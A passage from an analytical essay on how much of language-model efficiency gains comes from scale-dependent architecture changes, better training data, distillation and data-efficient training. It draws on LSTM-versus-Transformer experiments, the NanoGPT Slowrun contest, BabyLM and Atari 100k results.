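The estimate of zero progress is probably too low. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts models also grows with computation. The benefit is 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one study and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. If either is right, the imaginary developer makes some progress even against an ordinary Transformer, and scale-dependent inventions account for more than 88% of the total.

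The well-known estimate of a 3-fold yearly fall may still reflect real progress. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the data behind it include many models from after 2018, with different dates and amounts of computation. If later models had done no better than earlier ones with the same computation, the fit should in principle have found no progress over those years, but in practice it separates the effects of date and computation poorly.

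### Small experiments and large conclusions

The argument's biggest weakness is how far it extrapolates. As Epoch AI notes, the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends a fitted line across about five powers of ten, and a small error in the slope becomes a very large error in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the difference between the exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The same two algorithmic changes made up most of the gain throughout that range, so the finding that progress is concentrated is much more robust than the 3,360-fold total.

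That test still assumes the lines stay straight. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, and they acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might narrow the gap. But they trained on passages of only 128 tokens, and LSTMs have most trouble carrying information over long passages, so longer texts would probably have increased the Transformer's lead.

Counting FLOP can also undervalue an invention. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) argues that better model designs contributed mainly by making very large runs possible, because they kept training stable and fit it into memory. The removal experiments hint at this. AdamW cut the computation needed by a factor of only 1.67, but Gundlach and colleagues found that scaling up a Transformer without it was nearly impossible when each training step used more than 128 passages. Large runs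 need far more passages per step to keep thousands of chips busy.

The study is also limited because it takes its figure for better data from other papers, leaves out post-training and stops in 2023. Post-training may depend on scale too. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably does, because a model must occasionally succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, and small models may almost never succeed. But nobody has measured how the gain changes with computation.

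The two big inventions explain little of what has happened since. Both GPT-4 and gpt-oss-20b are Transformers, and GPT-4 came out a year after the Chinchilla correction, so something else must have produced most of the nearly 70-fold saving between them, whether better data, distillation, post-training or newer designs. Epoch AI's Ho says that by early 2026, models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does.

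### The best models and the cheapest ones

Observational evidence also suggests that scale matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, examines the training computation of 809 language models from October 2022 to March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It splits each score into the effect of computation, improvement shared by all developers over time, a fixed advantage for each developer, and a remainder specific to the model. The paper found that computation explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

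Yet the same study found that the computation needed to reach a low score, 15% after correcting for guesses, fell 50-fold among major developers and about 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The table shows how these results fit together, with each contribution in log-odds, a scale on which moving from 50% to 73% is one unit.

| Source of change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
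|---|---|---|
| Training computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Change in score | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared progress contributes the same 0.7 in both columns, equivalent to 7.5 times as much computation. At the frontier, it looks minor because actual computation grew nearly 5,000-fold. In the other column, computation fell, and shared progress and the developers' own methods together kept the score level. The midpoints of the study's first and last periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the 7.5-fold gain works out to roughly 3.5-fold a year, which is no slower than the estimates in the previous section. But the estimate for the middle period is as high as the one for the last, so the study doesn't show that progress was steady.

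The 8,000-fold figure is a poor guide to typical progress because it depends on the most efficient model among hundreds. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency can differ 41-fold between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developer and period. Even the 50-fold figure partly reflects distillation, because Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then training the smaller model to imitate the original.

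The frontier result also has weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training computation, so the researchers relied on an outside estimate. If that estimate is too high, so is the first row of the table, and the −1.3 for the model itself may partly reflect the error. When they dropped all estimates from that source, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model. Computation then contributed 1.5 units and shared progress 0.7, so scale still contributed the most, but by a smaller margin. The study also leaves out reasoning models, and including them made frontier progress somewhat less dependent on scale.

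Nearly all 809 models are Transformers, so the regression counts the Transformer's growing lead over older designs as an effect of computation. The result is therefore compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues. If a developer gains mainly by enlarging a Transformer, Mertens and colleagues attribute the gain to scale, while Gundlach and colleagues attribute it to an invention whose benefit grows with scale. If developers had found more inventions of this kind between 2022 and 2025, the benefit of extra computation should have grown over those years. The estimated benefit of a tenfold increase did rise, from 0.64 to 0.80 units, but Mertens and colleagues couldn't distinguish the rise from chance.

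### Counting the improvements since 2018

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to list the improvements to the core learning method since the Transformer. He says he has no experience training language models, and he relies heavily on the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. He attributes a 2-fold or 3-fold gain to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold to the smaller components in the removal experiments, and perhaps another 2-fold to newer tricks. He rounds the total to about 10-fold since 2018, or roughly 30% a year, excluding the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. This total doesn't cover all software progress, because he puts techniques for handling long texts, better use of hardware, better data and post-training in separate categories.

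Patel and Han later found something similar. They trained models with public recipes from 2019 to 2025, and six years of changes to the recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 3.7 at a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP. That budget is a hundred times the largest LSTM budget in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, though still tiny by commercial standards.

Byrnes finds these numbers impossible to reconcile with Amodei's guess of 4-fold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years of work on Transformers. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed during training. The company buys more chips, and communication between them cuts this to 40% until engineers restore it to 60%. The company may record a 1.5-fold software gain. But an outsider who already counts all the new chips as extra computation should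 record no software gain, since the chips are only back to 60%. The same double counting can happen when a new chip supports faster, less precise arithmetic and engineers adapt the training method to it.

One of several good objections from readers of the post was that Amodei gave a rate for 2025 and didn't say it had held for seven years. In the same passage he cited his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year. If the rate climbed steadily from 1.68 to 4, the total gain would be about 800-fold. Byrnes replied that progress was unlikely to have been much slower in 2020, when there were more easy improvements to find. He added that Amodei's account of frequent gains, some as large as 10-fold, implies a total of at least 3,000-fold. Even 800-fold is far more than Byrnes's own list can explain.

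Another reader assumed that Amodei's figure included better training data, which would remove much of the conflict. Byrnes doubts this because Amodei's examples are changes to the model's design and more efficient use of hardware. Amodei's wording is too vague to settle the question.

To challenge an early version of the post, which had allowed up to a 20-fold gain from hardware optimisation, a third reader collected published utilisation figures. These ranged from 30% on a single chip in 2019 to between 38% and 55% for large runs in 2022 to 2025. Byrnes rewrote that part, but the figures support his main case, because if utilisation has less than doubled, it can't have contributed much to a gain in the thousands.

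The same reader also objected that the removal experiments tested only six innovations, when the field has produced more than forty. One of the others, an optimiser called Muon, may alone give a 2-fold gain. A member of the research team answered that the study covers only 2012 to 2023, the same years as the estimate it is meant to explain. That is a fair defence of the study, but Byrnes's total for later years still relies on guesswork. His 10-fold figure could easily be several times too low, particularly if some newer designs work best at scales that no public experiment has reached.

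### What experiment would settle it

The most direct test is to train LSTMs with much more computation. The fitted formulas predict that a modern Transformer could match a $10^{21}$-FLOP LSTM with about $6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, a gap of nearly 200-fold. If the gap stayed near 30-fold, as in the small runs, the scale-dependent explanation would lose most of its support. At 40% utilisation, a run of $10^{21}$ FLOP takes about 700 hours on one H100 chip. An LSTM would take longer because it has to process text in order, and fair tuning would need many more runs, but the cost would still be trivial for a leading developer.

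The LSTM question concerns a change that developers made years ago, so explaining recent progress would take a broader experiment. Patel and Han have already built a small version, pairing seven model recipes with seven collections of training text at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, and they suggest repeating it at larger scales. Researchers could test several compute budgets up to perhaps $10^{22}$ FLOP, add mixture-of-experts models and newer optimisers, and give every model the same post-training. If newer recipes pulled further ahead as the budget grew, regardless of the text, that would favour scale-dependent inventions. If newer text gave most of the gain at every budget, better data would be the stronger explanation.

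## The case that better training data explains most of the gain

Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, yet it performs far better. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to the training text. Qwen3 learned from more text, and much of it closely resembled the tasks developers use to test their models. Forecasters usually split AI progress into computation and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. Millidge would count data separately, and he thinks it accounts for a large fraction of what others credit to algorithms.

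Millidge compares the change to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores during the twentieth century. A child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth will beat an equally gifted child who has never been to school, though the unschooled child may be better at many things the exam doesn't cover. Millidge guesses that Llama 2 would beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, a skill nobody tests.

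Dwarkesh Patel takes a similar view in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He doubts that models now need much less data to become competent at something, and thinks developers have mainly given them broader and better data. His claim goes further than Millidge's, because better data could explain most of the fall in required compute even if models had also become better at learning from each example.

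Millidge argues from experience in the field and offers no measurements. His comparison isn't controlled either, because training on more text also takes more computation.

### How developers improve training data

Training a model on a token of spam takes as much computation as training it on a token from a textbook, so removing the spam leaves more computation for useful text. Early filtering was crude. For example, OpenWebText, a 2019 collection, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Newer collections such as UltraFineWeb start from scrapes of the whole web and use a classifier trained to predict which pages will improve a model's performance.

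Developers also choose how much text to take from each source, which they call *mixing*. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods of optimising the mixture with using equal amounts of each source, in small language models trained on text from seven sources. The results are given in perplexity, which rises and falls with the loss, so lower is better. When the test also weighted the seven sources equally, the optimised mixtures ended between 19.66 and 20.17 and the equal mixture at 19.71. One method had been 3.5 points ahead partway through training, but its lead vanished. When the researchers left one source, Common Crawl, out of the training text and tested the models on it, all five methods reached a perplexity of about 40 or 41, compared with 49.2 for the equal mixture, and the advantage showed no sign of shrinking.

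To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues argue that if the training text has the same make-up as the test, a model that minimises its training loss on unlimited data also minimises its test loss. Selecting different data cannot lower the test loss further, although a good selection may help the model reach that minimum sooner. Better selection can produce a lasting gain only by reducing a mismatch between the training text and the test.

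Their experiment on *selecting* text shows how large such a gain can be. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters further on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and it averaged 17.2% on eight mathematics and science benchmarks. They then used a selection method called BLADE to keep only 60% of the text. The score was 17.5% when BLADE favoured text that resembled the web pages in general, and 31.3% when it favoured text that resembled worked maths problems. The model and the pool of text were the same in both cases, so the gain came from matching the training text to the kind of question in the benchmarks, as Millidge's argument predicts.

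Developers can also have a model write *synthetic text*, such as paraphrases of web pages or new exercises with solutions. Millidge cites Microsoft's Phi series of small models as evidence of how much performance can improve at a fixed size and training budget.

*Expert demonstrations* cover skills that people rarely write down step by step. Developers pay doctors, lawyers and scientists to write questions, model answers and the reasoning that connects them. Patel describes job listings for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings. He estimates each skill takes at least hundreds of experts. Millidge put the 2025 revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, at about a billion dollars each. Epoch AI's newsletter says OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. This spending shows that developers value the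 data highly, but it doesn't show how much computation the data saves, because developers would also buy it to give their best models new skills.

Part of that money pays for *reinforcement learning environments*, such as copies of shopping websites or computer file systems, where a model can practise. Patel sees reinforcement learning as a way to turn computation into data, because successful attempts become training examples. A model that almost never succeeds produces almost no such examples, but expert demonstrations can raise its success rate enough for it to learn from practice.

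The gains from this stage can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. The two had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. It's unclear whether this counts as data progress. Millidge himself lists reinforcement learning with automatic grading among the few big algorithmic advances, though he stresses how much it depends on the tasks. Epoch AI's Anson Ho sees some chance that o3 learned partly from the outputs of GPT-4.5, a much larger model.

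### The teacher's missing computation

If o3 did learn from GPT-4.5, the compute used to train o3 alone would understate what it took to produce it. The same problem arises whenever developers use distillation. DistilBERT, from 2019, is a clear example. If training its teacher, BERT, took 100 units of compute, training DistilBERT took 3. A database that lists only DistilBERT's own training run will show a 33-fold gain in efficiency, but the whole process took 103 units, slightly more than training BERT alone.

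The teacher's cost matters less if it has many students. Let $T$ be the teacher's training cost, $S$ the cost of each student and $n$ the number of students. Compared with training $n$ models the teacher's way, the saving is

$$\frac{nT}{T + nS}$$

With $T = 100$ and $S = 3$, one student gives a 0.97-fold saving, which is a small loss. Ten students give a 7.7-fold saving, and the figure approaches 33 only as the number of students becomes very large. Distillation therefore saves computation for a company that makes many small models from one big one.

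Synthetic text also takes computation that reported totals can omit. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) excludes the computation used to write the paraphrases its models train on, reasoning that this can happen outside the training loop. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter of the writing model, and training on a token takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. A writing model with three times as many parameters would therefore double the computation needed for a single pass over the text. For the study's largest models, which had 600 million parameters, that would be a writing model with 1.8 billion. Reusing the text in later runs would spread the added computation across them.

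Software progress could look much faster than it is if models learn from text written by stronger models whose training compute isn't counted. Known cases of this practice, called distillation, can't explain most of the measured progress, since including them barely changed the estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues. Hidden cases may matter more, because developers often don't disclose whether a stronger model wrote some of their training text. Anson Ho thinks data plays a large role but isn't convinced that the numbers support it as the main explanation.

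### Experiments that change only the data

Millidge suggested testing this directly by training an older and a newer model recipe on older and newer text, using the same computation each time. Patel and Han came close to this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which paired recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, six years of better text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

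The much larger size of the newer collections probably had little to do with this result. At 20 tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal run of $10^{19}$ FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText contains about 9 billion, so the models would hardly have run out of old text. The gain must have come mostly from the kind of text in the newer collections.

Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times the recipe gain, which makes the difference sound bigger than it is. On a log scale, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum. The two gains also overlap. Multiplied together they come to 44-fold, but the measured improvement from changing both was 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 combination, the credit depends on which change comes first:

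| Order of changes | Gain credited to data | Gain credited to recipes |
|---|---|---|
| New text first, then new recipe | 12-fold | 1.25-fold |
| New recipe first, then new text | 4-fold | 3.7-fold |

Data comes out ahead in both rows, but only just in the second.

The answer also depends on the test. The Pile, a 2020 collection of 22 sources including scientific papers, patents and program code, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest this is because their benchmarks consist of questions in ordinary English, and much of the Pile's text is little help with those. A coding benchmark might have reversed the order.

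Small experiments on data can also mislead. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that minor changes to the training settings could reverse the ranking of datasets, because each dataset has its own best settings. Patel and Han reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by fitting the learning rate (the size of the adjustments during training) for most of their recipes and checking at one budget that their choices were close to the best.

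It is also unclear whether the 12-fold gain would hold at commercial scale. Patel and Han think that good filtering may matter less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. Strict filtering would also leave developers with too little text for a long training run, so they would have to repeat it many times. On the other hand, the experiment mostly compared selections from the same web pages. It left out expert demonstrations, reinforcement learning and new methods of writing synthetic text, which leading developers now spend heavily on.

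### How GPT-2 became 600 times cheaper

GPT-2, OpenAI's leading model of 2019, cost about 43,000 dollars to train. In early 2026, nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, reached the same score for about 73 dollars. The score, called CORE, combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. In *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026), Karpathy credits newer chips, faster software, better algorithms and better text, without saying how much each contributed. Steven Byrnes offers a split in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he says "might be something like" this:

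| Source of the saving | Factor | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | Epoch AI's general trend of 30% a year, over seven years |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Byrnes's judgement |
| Fitting the software to the hardware | 2.5 | Byrnes's judgement |
| Better data | 8 | Byrnes's judgement |
| Total | 600 | Chip-hours multiplied by rental prices |

Only the 600-fold total comes from the two training runs. The hardware factor is based on real prices, but it reflects an average trend rather than the specific chips that OpenAI and Karpathy used. The factors for algorithms, software tuning and data are guesses. The data factor is what remains when we divide 600 by the other three, so any error in them changes it. Data would have contributed only about 3-fold if algorithms had contributed 10-fold and software tuning 3-fold, but nearly 17-fold if they had contributed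 3-fold and 2-fold.

The 600-fold figure is a fall in cost, and much of that fall has nothing to do with efficient learning. In Byrnes's split, hardware prices and software tuning together account for 15-fold. The remaining 40-fold is the fall in training computation, or about 1.7-fold a year. Better data accounts for a little over half of that 40-fold fall on a log scale.

Byrnes gives data a large factor mainly because nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu, a carefully selected set of educational web pages, while GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit. He would be shocked if that didn't matter a lot for tests of knowledge and reasoning. A later change to nanochat supports his view. In March 2026, its contributors switched from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix, a collection from Nvidia, and the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. They may have adjusted other settings too, but a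 1.4-fold saving suggests that even well-filtered text left a lot of room for improvement. Training nanochat on text like GPT-2's would cost very little and would replace the guess of 8 with a measurement.

### Evidence from released models

If better data mainly prepares models for particular tests, progress should be fastest on the abilities that developers target. Zhang and colleagues' results roughly fit this pattern. The best scores at a given compute budget rose in mathematics but held steady on four tasks that test knowledge and multi-step reasoning. Mathematics suits synthetic data and reinforcement learning particularly well because a computer can check many of the answers.

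The stability is less striking than it sounds, because the later periods in the study are only three months long. If required compute fell 3-fold a year, it would fall only 1.3-fold in three months, which would hardly change the scores. Stronger evidence is that the old limits mostly held for another 2,400 models released up to March 2026, again with mathematics as the main exception.

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the rise in mathematics scores. Zhang and colleagues checked whether newer models did better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, than their scores on an older test would predict. They found no clear sign that they did, though they couldn't rule out a modest effect. The rise was also concentrated among models with large training budgets, so much of the benefit of better data may have depended on scale.

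Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar difference between tests. Progress on three measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models appeared, but progress on a fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, did not. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on these conditions. This is only one benchmark and one possible explanation, but the result is what we would expect if recent training taught particular ways of working more than a general ability to learn.

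Models with public weights trail the best closed models by only about four months, and Patel also infers from this that data is important. The inference is weak because trailing developers have ways to catch up besides training on a rival's outputs (distillation). They can read published research, hire experienced staff, and make their own discoveries. Even if they caught up entirely through distillation, that would show only that data is easy to copy. The leader might still have built the original model with better algorithms.

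Some evidence fits the data view poorly. Ho and colleagues found the 3-fold yearly fall for predicting ordinary text. Preparing a model for exam questions shouldn't help much with that, although filtering might, if it raises the share of text that resembles Wikipedia. Their attempt to separate the data part from the model-size part is too uncertain to settle the matter. In image classification, algorithms have achieved a lot without new data. Researchers there mostly compare methods on a standard collection of labelled images, yet *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that better algorithms contributed about as much as extra compute.

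Recent figures from OpenAI are also hard to attribute to exam preparation. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses how well 13 OpenAI models, before any post-training, predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to 2025 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast. Larger models, better algorithms or more code in the training text could each have contributed.

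### When better data counts as better learning

Improving the data leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. If a developer swaps random web pages for textbooks and the model then needs a tenth as many tokens, the saving comes from the textbooks. The model is no better at learning, just as a student who gets a better teacher is no cleverer. Compute efficiency has still improved, and anyone who can get the same textbooks will get the same saving.

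Whether data efficiency has improved depends on which data we count. Suppose a developer filters 10 trillion tokens down to 1 trillion, and a model trained on the smaller set does just as well as one trained on the full set. The model processed a tenth as much text, but the developer still had to collect all 10 trillion tokens. The amount collected matters more in fields where text is scarce, because filtering can't produce material that nobody has written.

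Synthetic text is harder to classify. If a strong model writes exercises for a weaker one, it passes on what it learned from its own training data, so the weaker model has indirectly drawn on far more data than its own token count shows. But if a model rewrites a limited set of documents and learns more about their contents by training on the result, the system as a whole has become more data-efficient, even though this takes extra computation and the underlying training algorithm hasn't changed.

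Better data can also make a model a better learner later. A model that has studied good explanations of many subjects may need fewer examples of a new one, because it starts with a better prior. Millidge is pessimistic about this because he thinks a system with the core ability to learn wouldn't need experts to cover every skill so exhaustively. The effort this takes has made him expect human-level AI somewhat later. He also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new model designs from DeepSeek and Google and the Muon optimiser.

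High benchmark scores can't show whether he is right, because developers may have prepared their models for those benchmarks. A better test would be to give an older and a newer model the same few examples of a task that neither developer had anticipated, and compare how much each model improves.

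## Experiments that hold the amount of data fixed

Better learning is hard to distinguish from better text when both change at once. Researchers can separate the two by giving every method the same small dataset and working out how much more data an ordinary method would need to do equally well. In these tests, data efficiency has improved roughly 3-fold to 13-fold for text, depending on the comparison, and several hundredfold for Atari video games. Most of the gain comes from using far more computation on each example.

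### Repeating the same text

The simplest way to get more out of a fixed body of text is to train on it several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and varied how often each model saw its text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass through 178 billion. Both processed the same number of tokens and so used the same computation, which means that the first few repeats are almost as useful as new text.

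Later repeats are worth less. Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the Chinchilla law by replacing the number of training tokens with an effective number,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + r\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/r}\right)\right]$$

where $U$ is the amount of unique text, $R$ is the number of passes and $r$ is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, and sixteen are worth 10.6 times. No number of passes is worth more than 16.4 times.

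Even that ceiling is too high for ordinary training. When Kim and colleagues repeated a small body of text many times, the loss on new text eventually began to rise, which can't happen under the formula. The model was *overfitting*, or memorising its training text at the expense of predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues had also seen this, and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit.

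### Stronger regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how far the loss could fall on 200 million tokens of web text if computation were unlimited. Their baseline was a standard training recipe with the best number of passes over the data, learning rate and model size they could find. It reached a loss of 3.75. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

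They then increased *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update and so makes memorising harder. Developers usually set it to 0.1, but the best value here was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest. With these settings, larger models always did better. A curve fitted to the results for four model sizes levels off at a loss of 3.43, which is the estimate for an infinitely large model.

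The third step was to train several models with 300 million parameters each and average their predictions. These *ensemble* members trained on the same text and differed only in their random starting parameters and the order in which they saw it. Three of them together reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated limit for infinitely many members was 3.34, and it fell to 3.27 when each member made more passes with a weaker penalty. Each member then overfits more, but the members make different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single network tends to rely on one of several useful patterns in its data, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

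Finally, they combined the two approaches and estimated that infinitely many infinitely large models would together reach a loss of 3.17. To convert losses into amounts of text, they repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and estimated how much text the standard recipe would need to match each result.

| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Saving in text at that limit | Saving with models actually trained |
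|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with repeated passes | 3.75 | 1-fold | 1-fold |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

The 5.17-fold figure depends on several layers of curve fitting, each based on only a few points. The 3.75-fold figure is safer to quote because it comes from five real models with 1.4 billion parameters each. It is also a gain over a baseline whose training could already repeat the text as many times as was useful.

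An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Distillation avoids most of that computation by training a single student model on the ensemble's output. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write new text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained without a teacher, which means it kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher helped, and its student roughly matched the 3.43 limit.

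One headline result from the same work is less convincing. Kim and colleagues took a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, slightly above the 39.2% of a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens, which they count as a 17.5-fold reduction in data. But the model trained on the full text used another team's settings. Updating the 4-billion-token model more often, on less text each time, raised its score from 30.6% to 34.5% before any repetition or ensembling, and the same change might have helped the full-text model too.

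### NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026, the research company Q Labs started an open contest on this problem called NanoGPT Slowrun (Q Labs, 2026). Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text and try to reach the lowest loss on held-out text. One track allows an hour on eight H100 chips, and another has almost no limit on compute.

Q Labs initially put its own starting entry at 2.4-fold data efficiency, measured against modded-nanogpt, a recipe tuned for speed. It later switched to nanochat, the small open-source project that reproduced GPT-2 cheaply. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, give nanochat's loss at eleven amounts of text from 100 million to 2 billion tokens. If an entry matches nanochat's loss at 1 billion tokens, its data efficiency is 10-fold. We can put the main records on that single scale:

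| Date (2026) | Main change | Loss | H100 chip-hours | Data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One large model with heavy weight decay | 3.402 | 6 | 3.9-fold |
| 27 February | Average of eight such models | 3.264 | 54 | 5.2-fold |
| 7 March | Each model also imitates the previous one | 3.126 | 128 | 8.0-fold |
| 19 March | Larger models that reuse some layers more often | 3.045 | 704 | 10-fold |
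| 23 April | More models and several smaller changes | 3.001 | 2,176 | 12.1-fold |
| June (q0) | 960 passes in total | 2.987 | Not published | 12.9-fold |

On a consistent scale, then, the figure rose from 3.9-fold, not 2.4-fold, to 10-fold in March. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that the March record used 18 billion parameters in total, or 180 for every token of unique text. Chinchilla's rule would call for 0.05 parameters per token.

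The q0 method reduces the compute needed to train an ensemble by taking its members from one long run rather than training each from scratch. Mandal and colleagues repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during the run and save a copy of the model each time the rate reaches its lowest point. Raising the rate again pushes the model towards a different solution, so the copies make somewhat different errors. Each new model also learns from the predictions of the copy before it, which carry more information than the text alone because they give a probability for every possible next token, not just the one that appeared. The researchers choose how much weight to give each copy when averaging their predictions by testing combinations on a small set of held-out text.

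With 256 passes in total, q0 reached about 12-fold, compared with 10-fold for eight separately trained models given the same number of passes. It needed only 56 passes to match those eight models. Without the step in which each copy learns from its predecessor, the 12-fold figure falls to about 10.8-fold. Increasing the total from 256 to 960 passes raised q0's figure only to 12.9-fold.

Mandal and colleagues also report a 16-fold gain on the average of three simple question-answering benchmarks. Nanochat's scores rise so slowly in this range that ordinary sampling error could move that number by two or three either way, so the 16-fold figure is not evidence of a larger gain.

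The choice of reference matters much more. Nanochat's recipe suits fast training on plentiful text, and with only 100 million tokens its loss is a poor 4.73. The model that Mandal and colleagues used reaches 3.802 after one ordinary pass through the same amount, which counts as 2.3-fold on this scale. After four passes it reaches 3.365, which counts as 4-fold. Any developer short of text would try four passes first. If four passes still count as about 4-fold with larger amounts of text, q0 is only about 3.2 times as data-efficient as this four-pass recipe. That is close to the 3.75-fold gain that Kim and colleagues measured against a similar baseline.

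### BabyLM and text that models write for themselves

BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training data, or 10 million in a smaller track, to approximate the amount of language a child hears. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, learned by filling in hidden words rather than predicting the next one. This method suits repeated training on the same text, because different words can be hidden on each pass. On the organisers' tests of grammar and language understanding, the best entries beat models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried presenting easy text before hard text, but mostly gained little.

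GPT-BERT, which mixed filling in hidden words with predicting the next one, won in 2024. No entry in the track that combined images and text beat the organisers' baselines. The organisers found a strong relationship between an entry's training computation and its average score. In 2025 they capped training at ten passes through the data, so that teams couldn't win just by training for longer. The tests and the text changed between years, so the scores can't be compared across years to show a trend. They measure language skills rather than knowledge or reasoning.

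A model can also generate more training text from the text it has. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025), Zitong Yang and colleagues searched a fixed collection for pairs of related documents, trained a model to write the second document from the first, and used it to produce new documents for pre-training. Unlike ordinary distillation, this needs no stronger teacher. Their models had 3 billion parameters and processed up to a trillion tokens, far more than in Slowrun. These models did better than ones that repeated the original text for the same number of training tokens, and achieved a substantial part of the improvement that 20 times as much unique text would have given.

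### Two hours of Atari

Research on games has measured data efficiency for longer. In reinforcement learning on a video game, the unit of data is a step, in which the agent sees the screen and chooses an action. The Atari 100k benchmark allows 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. For each game, researchers calculate

$$\frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human tester's score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

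so that 0 means no better than pressing buttons at random and 1 means human level.

Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues introduced the benchmark in 2019 with SimPLe, which learned to predict each game's video and practised inside its own predictions. SPR (Max Schwarzer and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to predict its own future internal description of the screen, which gave it something to learn from even when the score didn't change. EfficientZero (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) added this kind of self-prediction to MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model of the game. BBF (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023) instead used a larger network and many more updates for each step of play, without planning. EfficientZero V2 (Shengjie Wang and colleagues, 2024) improved the planning and extended the method to simulated robots.

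| Method | Year | Mean over 26 games | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
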